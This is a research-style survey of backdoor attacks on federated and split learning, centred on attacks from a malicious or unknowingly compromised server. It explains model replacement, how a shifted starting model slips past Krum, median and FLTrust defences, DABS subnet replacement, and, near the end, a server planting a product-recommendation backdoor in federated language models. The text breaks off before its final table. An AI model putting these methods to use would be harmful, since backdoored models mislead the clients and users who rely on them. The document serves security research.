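# Backdoor attacks from a trusted server in federated and split learning

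## How federated learning, split learning and backdoors work

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the clients that own it, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the results. Split learning has the same aim but divides the model, so that the client runs the first layers of a neural network and the server runs the rest. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model acts normally on other inputs. Most research on backdoors in these systems focuses on dishonest clients, but a server can also plant a backdoor, as can anyone who tampers with the models or data that an honest server uses.

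### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most widely used aggregation rule, meaning the formula by which the server combines what clients send. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

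1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the global model, which is the current shared model, together with a program that tells them how to train it.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes.
4. The server collects the results and averages them.
5. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins.

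Write wₜ for the parameters of the global model in round t, wₖ for the parameters that client k reaches after local training, nₖ for the number of examples client k holds, and n for the total held by the clients in that round. The server then computes

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples would get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the weights add up to one, the same formula also reads

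wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (wₖ − wₜ)

The difference wₖ − wₜ is the client update. The second form shows how far one client can move the model. The client with 100 examples, for instance, moves it by a tenth of its own update. But the server has to trust the example counts that clients report, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a compromised client can lie about its dataset size to gain influence.

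Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not work in general. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad model if the two had started from different random parameters, but one that did much better on the full training set than either original model if they had started from the same parameters. Federated averaging therefore needs every client to start each round from the same model, which the server provides.

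*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) divides federated systems into cross-device systems, with up to millions of phones or similar devices, and cross-silo systems, whose clients are organisations and usually number fewer than a hundred. Avent and colleagues estimate that the server in a cross-device system picks between 50 and 5,000 devices a round, and that any one device will probably take part only once in training a given model. A hospital in a cross-silo system can take part in every round and keep a record of what it received.

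### Uneven data and distillation

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the training data were divided at random among the clients, each client's average error would, in expectation, equal the average error over the whole dataset. Real clients hold non-IID data. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients can differ: some labels occur only in some places (kangaroos live in Australia or in zoos), people write the same word with different strokes, and one client may hold far more data than another. Most experiments simulate only the uneven labels, by dividing an ordinary dataset among clients by class.

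Non-IID data makes honest clients' updates differ from one another, so a defence that searches for unusual updates has trouble telling a malicious client from an honest one with unusual patients or handwriting. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list robust aggregation, a family of rules that limit the influence of outlying updates, among the defences that non-IID data weakens.

One remedy that Avent and colleagues mention is a small dataset, perhaps from a public source, that all parties share. Such a dataset also permits a different way of combining clients, called distillation. In distillation a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, including how confident the teacher is in each possible answer. Ensemble distillation uses several client models as teachers. The server runs each of them on the shared examples and averages their outputs:

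p̄(x) = (1 / m) · Σₖ pₖ(x)

Here m is the number of client models and pₖ(x) is the list of probabilities that model k assigns to the classes for example x. If one model gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being a car and 0.2 of being a truck, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the student trains towards the averages, 0.7 and 0.3. The client models can have different architectures because only their outputs are averaged. The shared examples need no labels, and the server may take them from a public collection or produce them with a generative model.

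### One training step of split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed split learning for data owners who lack the computing power to train a large network. The client holds the layers up to a chosen point, the cut layer, and the server holds everything above it. Call the client's part f and the server's part h. One training step on an example x with label y goes as follows:

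1. The client computes z = f(x) and sends z to the server along with the label. The values in z are the intermediate activations, which some papers call smashed data.
2. The server computes the prediction h(z) and compares it with y to get the loss, a number that measures the error.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, adjusts them, and arrives at the gradient g = ∂loss/∂z. This gradient describes how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly.
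4. The server sends g to the client, which carries the calculation on through f and adjusts its own layers.

If both sides follow the procedure, the result is the same as training the whole network on one machine. Gupta and Raskar prove this using the chain rule, since computing the derivative in two stages gives the same answer as computing it in one. Multiple clients take turns, each starting from the client-side parameters that the previous one left.

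*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports that when 100 clients trained an image classifier, each needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning, compared with 29.4 under federated learning. The paper also describes a U-shaped version for cases where the labels are sensitive, such as a patient's disease status. In that version, the client runs the last layers and computes the loss itself, so it never reveals the labels.

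The client depends on the server more in split learning than in federated learning. A federated client computes gradients from its own data and labels, while a client in basic split learning can update its layers only by using g, the gradient the server sends back.

### Backdoors and their two measures

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a simple example of a backdoor. The researchers trained a detector to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them to the training data, and labelled these as speed-limit signs. The detector recognised ordinary signs about as well as one trained without the altered pictures, but it classified most stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed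 it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. With the yellow square as the trigger, clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor, and the attack success rate was 90.3%.

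Both numbers are needed to judge a backdoor. A model that called every sign a speed limit would have an attack success rate of 100%, but testing it on ordinary signs would expose the fault. The trigger can also confuse a model that has no backdoor, so a fair test includes such a model and shows it the same trigger. In a second experiment, where the aim was any wrong answer, the yellow square lowered the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%.

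Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test set contains no triggers. Finding a backdoor by inspecting the network is even harder. Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons near the end of the detector's image-processing layers that became active only when the trigger was present, but they already knew what the trigger was. The rest of the network behaved as usual, which helps to explain why a backdoor can reduce clean accuracy so little.

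### What the server sends, and what a client can check

In federated learning, the server sends clients an initial model and then a new global model each round. In split learning, it sends them gradients, and in the U-shaped version it also sends the outputs of its own layers. Some servers also train on their own data or labels, which may never leave the server but still affect clients through the model or the gradients.

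| Channel | What the client can inspect | What the client cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model (federated) | Every parameter; accuracy on the client's own data | The data and training behind the model; an unknown trigger |
| Global model in each round (federated) | The same, and the change since an earlier round if the client kept a copy | Other clients' updates; whether the server averaged them correctly; whether other clients got the same model |
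| Gradient at the cut layer (split) | The numbers in the gradient | The server's layers; in the basic version, also the loss and the labels that the server really used |
| Outputs of the server's layers (U-shaped split) | The numbers, and the prediction and loss that the client computes from them | The server's layers |
| Data or labels on the server (either system) | Nothing, unless the server shares them | The examples, their labels and their origin |

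A federated client holds the complete model and can easily check its accuracy on its own data, but a backdoored model passes that check. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier model to compare with. A client also cannot redo the server's sum, because the other clients' updates are private. Avent and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that the server has done its work faithfully, but note that these are hard to set up for clients because the statement to prove involves other clients' inputs. A server can also send different models to different clients. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, treats this as a way for a malicious server to extract information about private data.

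A split-learning client sees less than a federated-learning client. In Gupta and Raskar's design, it draws its first parameters at random, so it need not accept a starting model from the server, but the server dictates the architecture and hides its own layers. If the server computed the gradient g from a different label or loss, the client would receive a list of numbers of the usual length and have no reference value to compare it with. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training. The U-shaped version is slightly better because the client computes the loss from its own labels, but the gradient for the client's first layers still passes through server layers that the client cannot see.

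### Three threats

Papers on backdoors in federated and split learning do not always distinguish between three kinds of attacker, although each kind needs different access and calls for different defences.

The most familiar attacker is a malicious client. The attacker owns a participating device or has broken into one, and either alters its training data or sends the server a false update. The attacker wants a model that other people will use and that fails when the trigger appears. Averaging dilutes each client's contribution, so one client in a cross-device system may achieve nothing. But in a cross-silo system, a single hospital or bank has a large weight and takes part in every round. Dilution is not a reliable protection even among many devices. Avent and colleagues cite work in which an attacker with 10% of the devices introduced a backdoor although the server was running anomaly detectors.

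A malicious server is one whose operator, or an intruder in control of it, deliberately corrupts training. The attacker needs administrator rights on the server. The attack may benefit the company that runs the service, a single employee or an outsider. Averaging does not weaken the attack, because the attacker writes the global model or the gradients directly. The attacker does not have the clients' raw data, so the examples used to build the backdoor must come from elsewhere. Much of the privacy literature is about a milder case, the honest-but-curious server, which reads everything it receives but follows the procedure. Encrypting client updates helps against a curious server but does not prevent a malicious one from sending clients a corrupted model.

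In the last threat, the server is honest, but its operator unknowingly uses a corrupted pre-trained model or dataset, either downloaded or produced with a generative model. The attacker is the supplier, or whoever tampered with the supply, and needs no access to the server or to any client. Gu and colleagues tested a simple version outside federated learning. A user took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a detector built from a clean model. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the clean one. The backdoor survived retraining in a much weaker form, but this was a single user retraining a few layers, so the result may not carry over to federated learning, where many clients retrain a whole model over hundreds of rounds.

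In a federated system, a poisoned starting model would reach every client at once, so no single client's update need look unusual. However, a supplier who has handed over the poisoned model cannot adjust it as training goes on. The operator is also a victim in this case and has every reason to test what it downloads. If the server itself is malicious, the attacker controls any check that runs on it.

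## 2017 to 2022: why defences assumed an honest server

Most backdoor defences of this period targeted one kind of attack, in which a few clients send the server enlarged, poisoned updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) showed that this attack could succeed with a single client in a single round.

### The attack from a client

To overcome the dilution that averaging causes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker multiply its update before sending it. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model x from the current global model wₜ, and its client has a weight of a in the server's average. The client sends the update

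(1 / a) · (x − wₜ)

A client with a weight of 0.1 multiplies its update, x − wₜ, by ten, and averaging shrinks it back to its original size. Late in training, the honest clients' updates mostly cancel out, so the new global model is close to x. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 clients of which ten took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. One malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without lowering clean accuracy. They measured success on rotated and cropped copies of only three pictures per feature, so the result is weak evidence of how the backdoor would work on other cars with the same feature. In a second test, the model learned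 to predict the next word from the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of them, or about eight users, could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found the attack less alarming. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and the attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, which could repair the model. The attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice than steady poisoning over many rounds.

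### Norm limits and added noise

An enlarged update is long. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the server can cap it. If Δ is an update and M is the limit, the server uses

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

With a limit of 3, the server divides an update of length 30 by ten and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit and kept within it. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but the backdoor weakened when the server also added a little random noise to every parameter. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one person, but privacy normally requires much more noise.

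Other experiments gave mixed results. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) reports attack success rates of 9% to 16% in three tests of a norm limit with noise. But in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), attacks on three word-prediction tasks still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time under a norm limit of 10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack got past a norm limit and noise if the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in a round, and that settings strict enough to stop it seriously damaged ordinary predictions. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes backdoors triggered by rare inputs. These got past all five defences tested when the attacker controlled the training on its clients and tuned its updates to keep their norms small.

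### Krum, the median and sign-based filtering

Another group of defences replaces the average with a rule that resists outliers. These rules come from research on Byzantine participants, which in distributed computing are machines that may behave in any way.

If four clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for one parameter, the average is 3.25, well above the first three values. The median is 1.05, and it would be the same if the last client sent 10,000. A server that uses the coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for every parameter. The trimmed mean works similarly, but the server discards the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) points out that such rules fail when more than half of the clients are malicious.

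Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced, compares whole updates. If n clients take part and at most f of them are malicious, the server gives each update a score:

score(k) = the sum of squared distances from update k to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. The proof behind Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one malicious client requires at least five clients. Suppose a fifth client joins the four above with an update of 1.3. Each score now adds the squared distances to the two nearest updates. The update of 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while the outlier at 10 scores about 155, so the server uses 1.0. In a variant called MultiKrum, the server averages several of the best-scoring updates. Engineers have often preferred MultiKrum because it works better in practice, but it had no proof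 of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Honest clients with non-IID data send widely scattered updates, so an attacker can exploit Krum by submitting a backdoored model that is close to the current global model and lies where the submissions are most densely clustered. The attacker doesn't need to scale up the update, because the server chooses one model instead of averaging them. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that controlling a tiny fraction of them gave the attacker a high chance of being chosen. Using the median instead discards much of what unusual but honest clients have learned. In the same paper, it lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

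Sign-based filtering uses only the direction of each change. In Robust Learning Rate, the server checks whether clients agree on raising or lowering each parameter. Where they disagree strongly, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the combined update. The method assumes that only malicious clients submit the changes a backdoor needs. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, note that the method becomes weaker with non-IID data, since honest clients then disagree too, and that it depends on the share of malicious clients.

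### FLTrust and the server's own data

All these rules compare clients with one another or with a fixed limit. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argued in *FLTrust* that this could never be enough, because any client might be malicious and the server had nothing reliable to compare them with. They gave the server its own small, clean "root dataset", which might hold 100 examples that employees had collected and labelled by hand.

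In each round, the server trains the global model on the root dataset and obtains its own update, u₀. It compares every client update uₖ with u₀ and calculates a trust score:

TSₖ = max(0, cos(uₖ, u₀))

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The server then rescales each client update to the length of u₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

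u = Σₖ TSₖ · (‖u₀‖ / ‖uₖ‖) · uₖ / Σₖ TSₖ

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). One client sends (2, 0), which gets a score of 1 and is scaled down to (1, 0). Another sends (0.3, 0.4), which gets a score of 0.6 and is scaled up to (0.6, 0.8). A malicious client sends (−100, 0), which gets a score of zero and so has no effect on the weighted average, which is (0.85, 0.3).

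The table shows one of the tests by Cao and colleagues, in which the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients training a CIFAR-10 classifier on non-IID data. Each malicious client multiplied its update by 100.

| Aggregation rule | Clean accuracy without an attack | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 84% | 10% | 100% |
| Krum | 46% | 56% | 7% |
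| Trimmed mean | 76% | 78% | 96% |
| Median | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 82% | 2% |

Under federated averaging, the attack made the model unusable, which an operator would notice at once. This probably happened because twenty clients each multiplied their updates by 100, which together is far more than model replacement needs. The median and trimmed mean kept the model usable but did not stop the backdoor. On a handwritten-digit dataset, however, the median held the attack success rate to 1%, so a rule's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another. Krum stopped the backdoor here because the attacker sent huge updates instead of staying close to the global model, but clean accuracy with Krum was only 46% even without an attack.

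FLTrust did best, but it depends on the root dataset. Even without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when 80% of that dataset came from a single class. Cao and colleagues also acknowledged that FLTrust might fail if someone poisoned the root dataset, either through the internet or as a malicious insider. They considered the danger small because an operator could cheaply collect 100 clean examples. The defence thus makes it more important than before that the server's data can be trusted.

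### Why researchers trusted the server

The simplest reason defences assumed an honest server is that the server runs the defence, so an attacker who controls the server can switch it off. A better aggregation rule therefore offers little protection in that case.

The operator also usually owns the finished model, so a backdoor would sabotage its own product. This is a reasonable argument about the operator's motives, but it does not rule out intruders, dishonest employees or poisoned data from a supplier.

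Finally, the known attackers were clients. A phone-based system accepts devices that nobody has inspected, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that with millions of participants no one could ensure that all were honest. A server, by contrast, is one machine or group of machines that a company can guard. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that most existing backdoor attacks were designed for systems with an honest server and several malicious participants.

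Papers on attacks and defences stated the assumption explicitly, usually in a sentence or two on what the attacker can do. Cao and colleagues specify that "the attacker does not compromise the server". *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) assumes "an honest server who endeavors to eliminate the attack". The wording hardly changed in later years. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), Fang and Chen give the attacker full control over its own clients but none over the server. Ding and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers cannot "disrupt the server's aggregation process".

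A few researchers objected early. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) criticised most work on Byzantine machines for "ignoring the possibility of Byzantine servers". The paper deals with systems that copy the server's job onto several machines, so that training can survive if some of them misbehave. This helps when an intruder takes over one machine, but not when the attacker operates all of them.

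### Secure aggregation

Privacy researchers, meanwhile, treated the server as a possible attacker. A client's update can reveal something about the data behind it, and a server can tamper with training to make clients reveal more. In split learning, for instance, feature-space hijacking uses the server's gradients to make a client's layers expose private inputs. Yet research on privacy and research on security stayed largely separate. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues compared 16 surveys of federated learning and found that only one tried to cover both.

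The main protection for client updates is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. If two clients have updates of 0.9 and 1.1 and agree on 5, one sends 5.9 and the other sends −3.9. The server can't work out either update from its message, but the messages add up to 2.0, the correct total.

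Secure aggregation protects the clients' privacy but also hides malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that it makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a client. Krum, the median and FLTrust all require access to individual updates, so an operator cannot simply add them to the standard protocol. Norm limits are easier to combine with secure aggregation, at least in principle. Sun and colleagues suggested that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates were within the limit, although doing this efficiently was still a research problem.

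Like any other way of encrypting updates, secure aggregation does not check the model that the server sends out.

### When every client starts from the wrong place

The honest-server assumption also affects what the defences can detect. Suppose the server should send clients the model s but sends s + b, where b is a shift that contains a backdoor. Assume for the moment that local training moves client k by the same amount uₖ from either starting point. The client then returns

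vₖ = s + b + uₖ

The shift cancels when the server compares any two clients:

vⱼ − vₖ = uⱼ − uₖ

It also cancels when the server compares a client with the model it sent out:

vₖ − (s + b) = uₖ

The defences use these quantities. Krum measures distances between clients, a norm limit caps the length of uₖ, and sign-based filtering uses the signs of uₖ. In the version of the norm limit that *Attack of the Tails* tested, the server measures the length from the global model it has just sent. In FLTrust, the server's own update also starts from s + b, so its cosines with the clients' updates do not change either. Each client therefore looks the same to these defences as it would without the shift.

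An aggregation rule A of this kind therefore returns its usual answer plus b:

A(s + b + u₁, …, s + b + uₘ) = A(s + u₁, …, s + uₘ) + b

In the earlier example, four clients start from zero and make updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The median is 1.05, so the malicious client's 10 has almost no effect. If the malicious client is removed and the server instead sends the three honest clients a starting value of 10, they make the same updates as before and return 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1. The median is now 11.0, compared with 1.0 from an honest start at zero, so taking the median removes none of the 10 that the server added. No value is an outlier, and no client has moved more than 1.1 from its starting value.

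The same reasoning applies whether the server's operator added b deliberately or downloaded a poisoned model without knowing it. In the second case, an honest operator could run all of these defences correctly and see nothing wrong.

The derivation assumes that clients make the same updates from every starting point, whereas real clients' gradients depend on where they start. Suppose training on the honest clients' data moves a parameter towards 1, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each round. From a starting value of 10, the parameter goes to 8.2, then to about 6.8, and after ten rounds it is near 2, so honest training has removed most of the shift. A norm limit could slow this repair. If the limit were 1, the server would cut the first correction from 1.8 to 1.

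Honest training can overwrite a backdoor, but a backdoor can also persist in parameters that honest data barely affect, since ordinary examples do not contain the trigger. In the client-side experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors planted early in training tended to disappear quickly because honest updates were still large enough to overwrite them, while those planted near the end lasted much longer. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences also lasted longer in the word-prediction model, where clients changed the parameters for a word only if it occurred in their own data. A backdoor in a poisoned starting model must survive training from the first round, when honest updates are largest, whereas a malicious server can wait until late in training or plant the backdoor again whenever it fades.

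## 2023: the first backdoors attempted from the server

Two papers from early 2023 tested whether a dishonest server could plant a backdoor while every client was honest. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) mostly failed to plant one. In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked federated learning and reached an attack success rate of 100%. The most likely reason for the difference is that a federated server writes the whole model, while a split-learning server writes only its own layers.

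### Reaching split-learning clients through gradients

Tajalli and colleagues used the basic form of split learning, in which the server has the labels. Their attacker controlled the server and knew the architecture of the clients' layers. It also had its own dataset, as large as each client's and drawn from the same distribution. It could not see or change the clients' data or parameters, but it aimed to backdoor the whole network, including the clients' layers.

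The researchers trained three image classifiers (LeNet, StripNet and ResNet9) on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They ran the attack with one, three, five and seven clients and cut each network at three depths. The trigger was a square of 8 × 8 random pixels, which covers about 8% of an MNIST picture. They chose conditions that favoured the attacker, so that a failure would be informative.

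In their first method, the server secretly ran a surrogate client, which is a copy of the client's layers with its own parameters. Half of the surrogate's training pictures carried the trigger. The server then combined the honest client's loss with the surrogate's:

L = α · L_honest + (1 − α) · L_surrogate

With α at 0.04, the lowest value tested, the poisoned side made up 96% of the total. Yet this weighting has less effect on the honest client than it seems to. The surrogate's loss does not depend on the honest client's activations z, so if the server differentiates L in the usual way, the honest client receives

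∂L / ∂z = α · ∂L_honest / ∂z

The surrogate's pictures affect this gradient only by changing the server's layers, which the honest client's own examples then pass through.

The table lists the highest attack success rates that Tajalli and colleagues report for the surrogate client. With ten classes, random guessing would give 10%.

| Dataset | LeNet | StripNet | ResNet9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 90% | 100% | 60% |
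| Fashion-MNIST | 73.5% | 78.6% | 40–50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Above the clean accuracy of about 60%, in some runs with one client | 78.7% | No success |

These are the best cases. On MNIST, the attack worked against LeNet and StripNet in almost every run at the two shallower cuts, but its success rate against ResNet9 stayed close to zero in all but two runs. On the other two datasets, most runs failed, and many of the exceptions had only one honest client. The researchers divided the training data equally among the clients and the attacker, so the attacker's share fell from half with one honest client to an eighth with seven. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of more clients from the effect of less data for the attacker. Every run also used the same random seed, which makes it hard to tell a real trend from chance in results that fluctuated this much.

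Attack success fell at the deepest cut, where the attack on LeNet failed completely even on MNIST. This cut was still shallow. In LeNet and StripNet, the client held two convolutional layers (layers of learned image filters) instead of one. Moving from the first cut to the second added no filters to the client's part of these two networks, which may be why the results at those cuts were so similar.

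The second method used an autoencoder, a type of network that normally learns to reproduce its input. The attacker instead trained it to turn a clean picture's activations into those a backdoored client would have produced for the same picture with the trigger. The server passed half of the incoming activations through the autoencoder before using them. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the attack success rate was close to zero in most runs. It was often below the 10% expected from guessing, so Tajalli and colleagues suspect that the altered activations taught the network to move triggered pictures away from the target class.

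### Why the authors called split learning resistant

Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures with a simplified network that has one neuron per layer. A client adjusts a weight in proportion to the product of the error signal δ, which comes from the server, and the weight's input a, which comes from the client's data.

change in weight = −(learning rate) · δ · a

The server can alter δ but not the input a. If the picture had contained the trigger, a would have been a different number, a′. To make an honest client learn what a poisoned one would, the server would have to multiply δ by a′ / a, and by a further ratio for each layer below, without seeing the values in any of these ratios.

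If a is 0.2 on a clean picture and would be 0.8 with the trigger, the server would need to make δ four times as large. But a real neuron has many inputs, and another might be 0.5 in both cases, so δ would need to stay the same for that input's weight. Both weights use the same δ, so no value gives both the right update.

This argument shows that the server cannot copy the training of a poisoned client. It does not rule out a backdoor produced by some other gradient, and the authors say only that success "seems unlikely". Their own MNIST results show that the client's layers need not learn the trigger at all. A few layers of filters apparently preserve a simple pattern well enough for it to reach the server, where the remaining layers have learned to respond to it.

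Further tests partly supported this explanation. The attack worked equally well on handwritten letters, which resemble MNIST digits, but still failed on a five-class version of Fashion-MNIST. Cutting the MNIST training set to 10,000 pictures made no difference. Trigger size did matter. In early runs with a 4 × 4 square, the best result on MNIST was 30%.

The researchers also took the network with a 100% attack success rate, joined its two parts and retrained only the last layer on clean data. The rate fell to 57% on MNIST's handwritten digits and to almost nothing on images of letters and clothing. Tajalli and colleagues count all three results as failures, although a backdoor that works more than half the time would still be a risk for anyone using the digit model.

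They concluded that split learning is "highly resistant" to these attacks because two methods had mostly failed under conditions that favored the attacker. They also expected that an attacker with slightly more access, such as control of one client, could do better. Their evidence covers only those two methods, and researchers who tried others in 2024 and 2025 had more success.

### Replacing part of the global model

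A federated server can put a backdoor in every layer directly. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) had already used this ability for a legitimate purpose, which was to let model owners prove that a client had stolen their model. A trusted server trained the global model to give chosen answers to 100 secret images of patterned noise. This backdoor served as a watermark, since only a copy of the owner's model would give those answers. The server needed no client data, and the method worked with any aggregation rule because the server applied it after aggregation.

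In one test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When the server planted the watermark only in the starting model, the final model gave the chosen answer for about 15% of the secret images, not far above guessing. When the server retrained the watermark after every round, the figure was about 99%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes the method of generating the images as a baseline for many later watermarks.

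Sun, Li and colleagues gave the same write access to a malicious server, and used the same dataset, number of clients and network type (VGG-16). Their attack, DABS ("data-agnostic backdoor attack at the server"), builds on subnet replacement. The server trains a very narrow network, one neuron wide in each layer in these experiments, to produce a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. It then writes this network into the global model in place of a few existing neurons. A picture with the trigger activates the inserted neurons and pushes the model towards the target class, while the rest of the model handles ordinary pictures much as before.

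The attacker needs images to train the inserted part, but the images can be unlabeled and don't have to resemble the clients' data. Sun, Li and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, a public dataset. The server began the attack once the global model had converged, at around round 50 with IID data and round 100 with non-IID data, and repeated the replacement every ten rounds.

The researchers compared DABS with one malicious client that poisoned its data every round, one malicious client that inserted the same kind of subnet every round, and a server that made the replacement only once, at the end of training. The table shows the final attack success rate, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The triggers were a white patch and a logo.

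| Attack | White patch, IID | White patch, non-IID | Logo, IID | Logo, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client poisons its data | 100%; 1.75 | 0.02%; 5.98 | 12.34%; 1.47 | 13.27%; 5.94 |
| Client inserts a subnet | 99.92%; 0.93 | 84.08%; 3.28 | 8.89%; 1.24 | 12.55%; 3.64 |
| Server inserts a subnet once | 96.84%; 3.29 | 100%; 0.28 | 99.60%; 7.85 | 99.81%; 0.54 |
| DABS | 100%; 0.42 | 100%; 0.17 | 99.76%; 0.26 | 99.86%; 0.23 |

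With the white patch and IID data, a single malicious client did as well as the server in the final round, although the client's success rate had fluctuated severely during training. The server had a clearer advantage with non-IID data, and a very large one with the logo. However, the client attacks are fairly weak baselines. The paper does not describe either one as using the enlarged updates that make model replacement so effective.

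The one-time replacement makes the same kind of change to the model as DABS, but with IID data it lowered clean accuracy by 3.29 or 7.85 points, while DABS lowered it by less than half a point. This is possibly because clients keep training between replacements under DABS, so the rest of the network adapts to the lost neurons. If so, honest clients repair the attack's side effects and make the attack harder to notice.

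Because the server replaces neurons repeatedly, it is also hard to say how long the backdoor would last on its own. Sun, Li and colleagues did not test what happens when the server stops replacing neurons and honest training continues. They describe the attack as hard to detect, but their evidence is the small loss of clean accuracy, and they tested no defence. A hospital that kept earlier copies of the global model might notice that the parameters of a few neurons jumped every tenth round.

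### What each server can change

The two papers differ mostly because their servers have different access to the model. A backdoor in an image classifier needs a path through the layers from the trigger's pixels to the target class. A federated server can modify every layer on that path and then test the finished model locally. In split learning, the server cannot read or directly modify the first layers, so the attacker has to hope that the trigger survives them or try to change them through gradients.

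The difference in access also affects what data the attacker needs. Tajalli and colleagues gave their attacker images from the same distribution as the clients' because it had to imitate layers it could not see. DABS could use unrelated images because the server had the real model.

The two papers are not a controlled comparison, however, because they used different networks and triggers, and one group tried to create the backdoor through training while the other inserted a ready-made one. Neither group tested subnet replacement on the server's half of a split network. The MNIST results suggest that it might work there if the cut is shallow and the trigger is simple.

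### Later attacks on the federated global model

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to language models that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. The attack was meant to make the model recommend a particular business when a user asked a certain kind of question and answer normally otherwise. The malicious server changed the model only once, just before releasing the final version, so that no later training round could weaken the backdoor.

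Their results only partly support the claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the clients' data. They planted the backdoor by training the final model further on a small set of questions and answers, and tried several sources for that set. In the test below, four clients trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and another language model scored its ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

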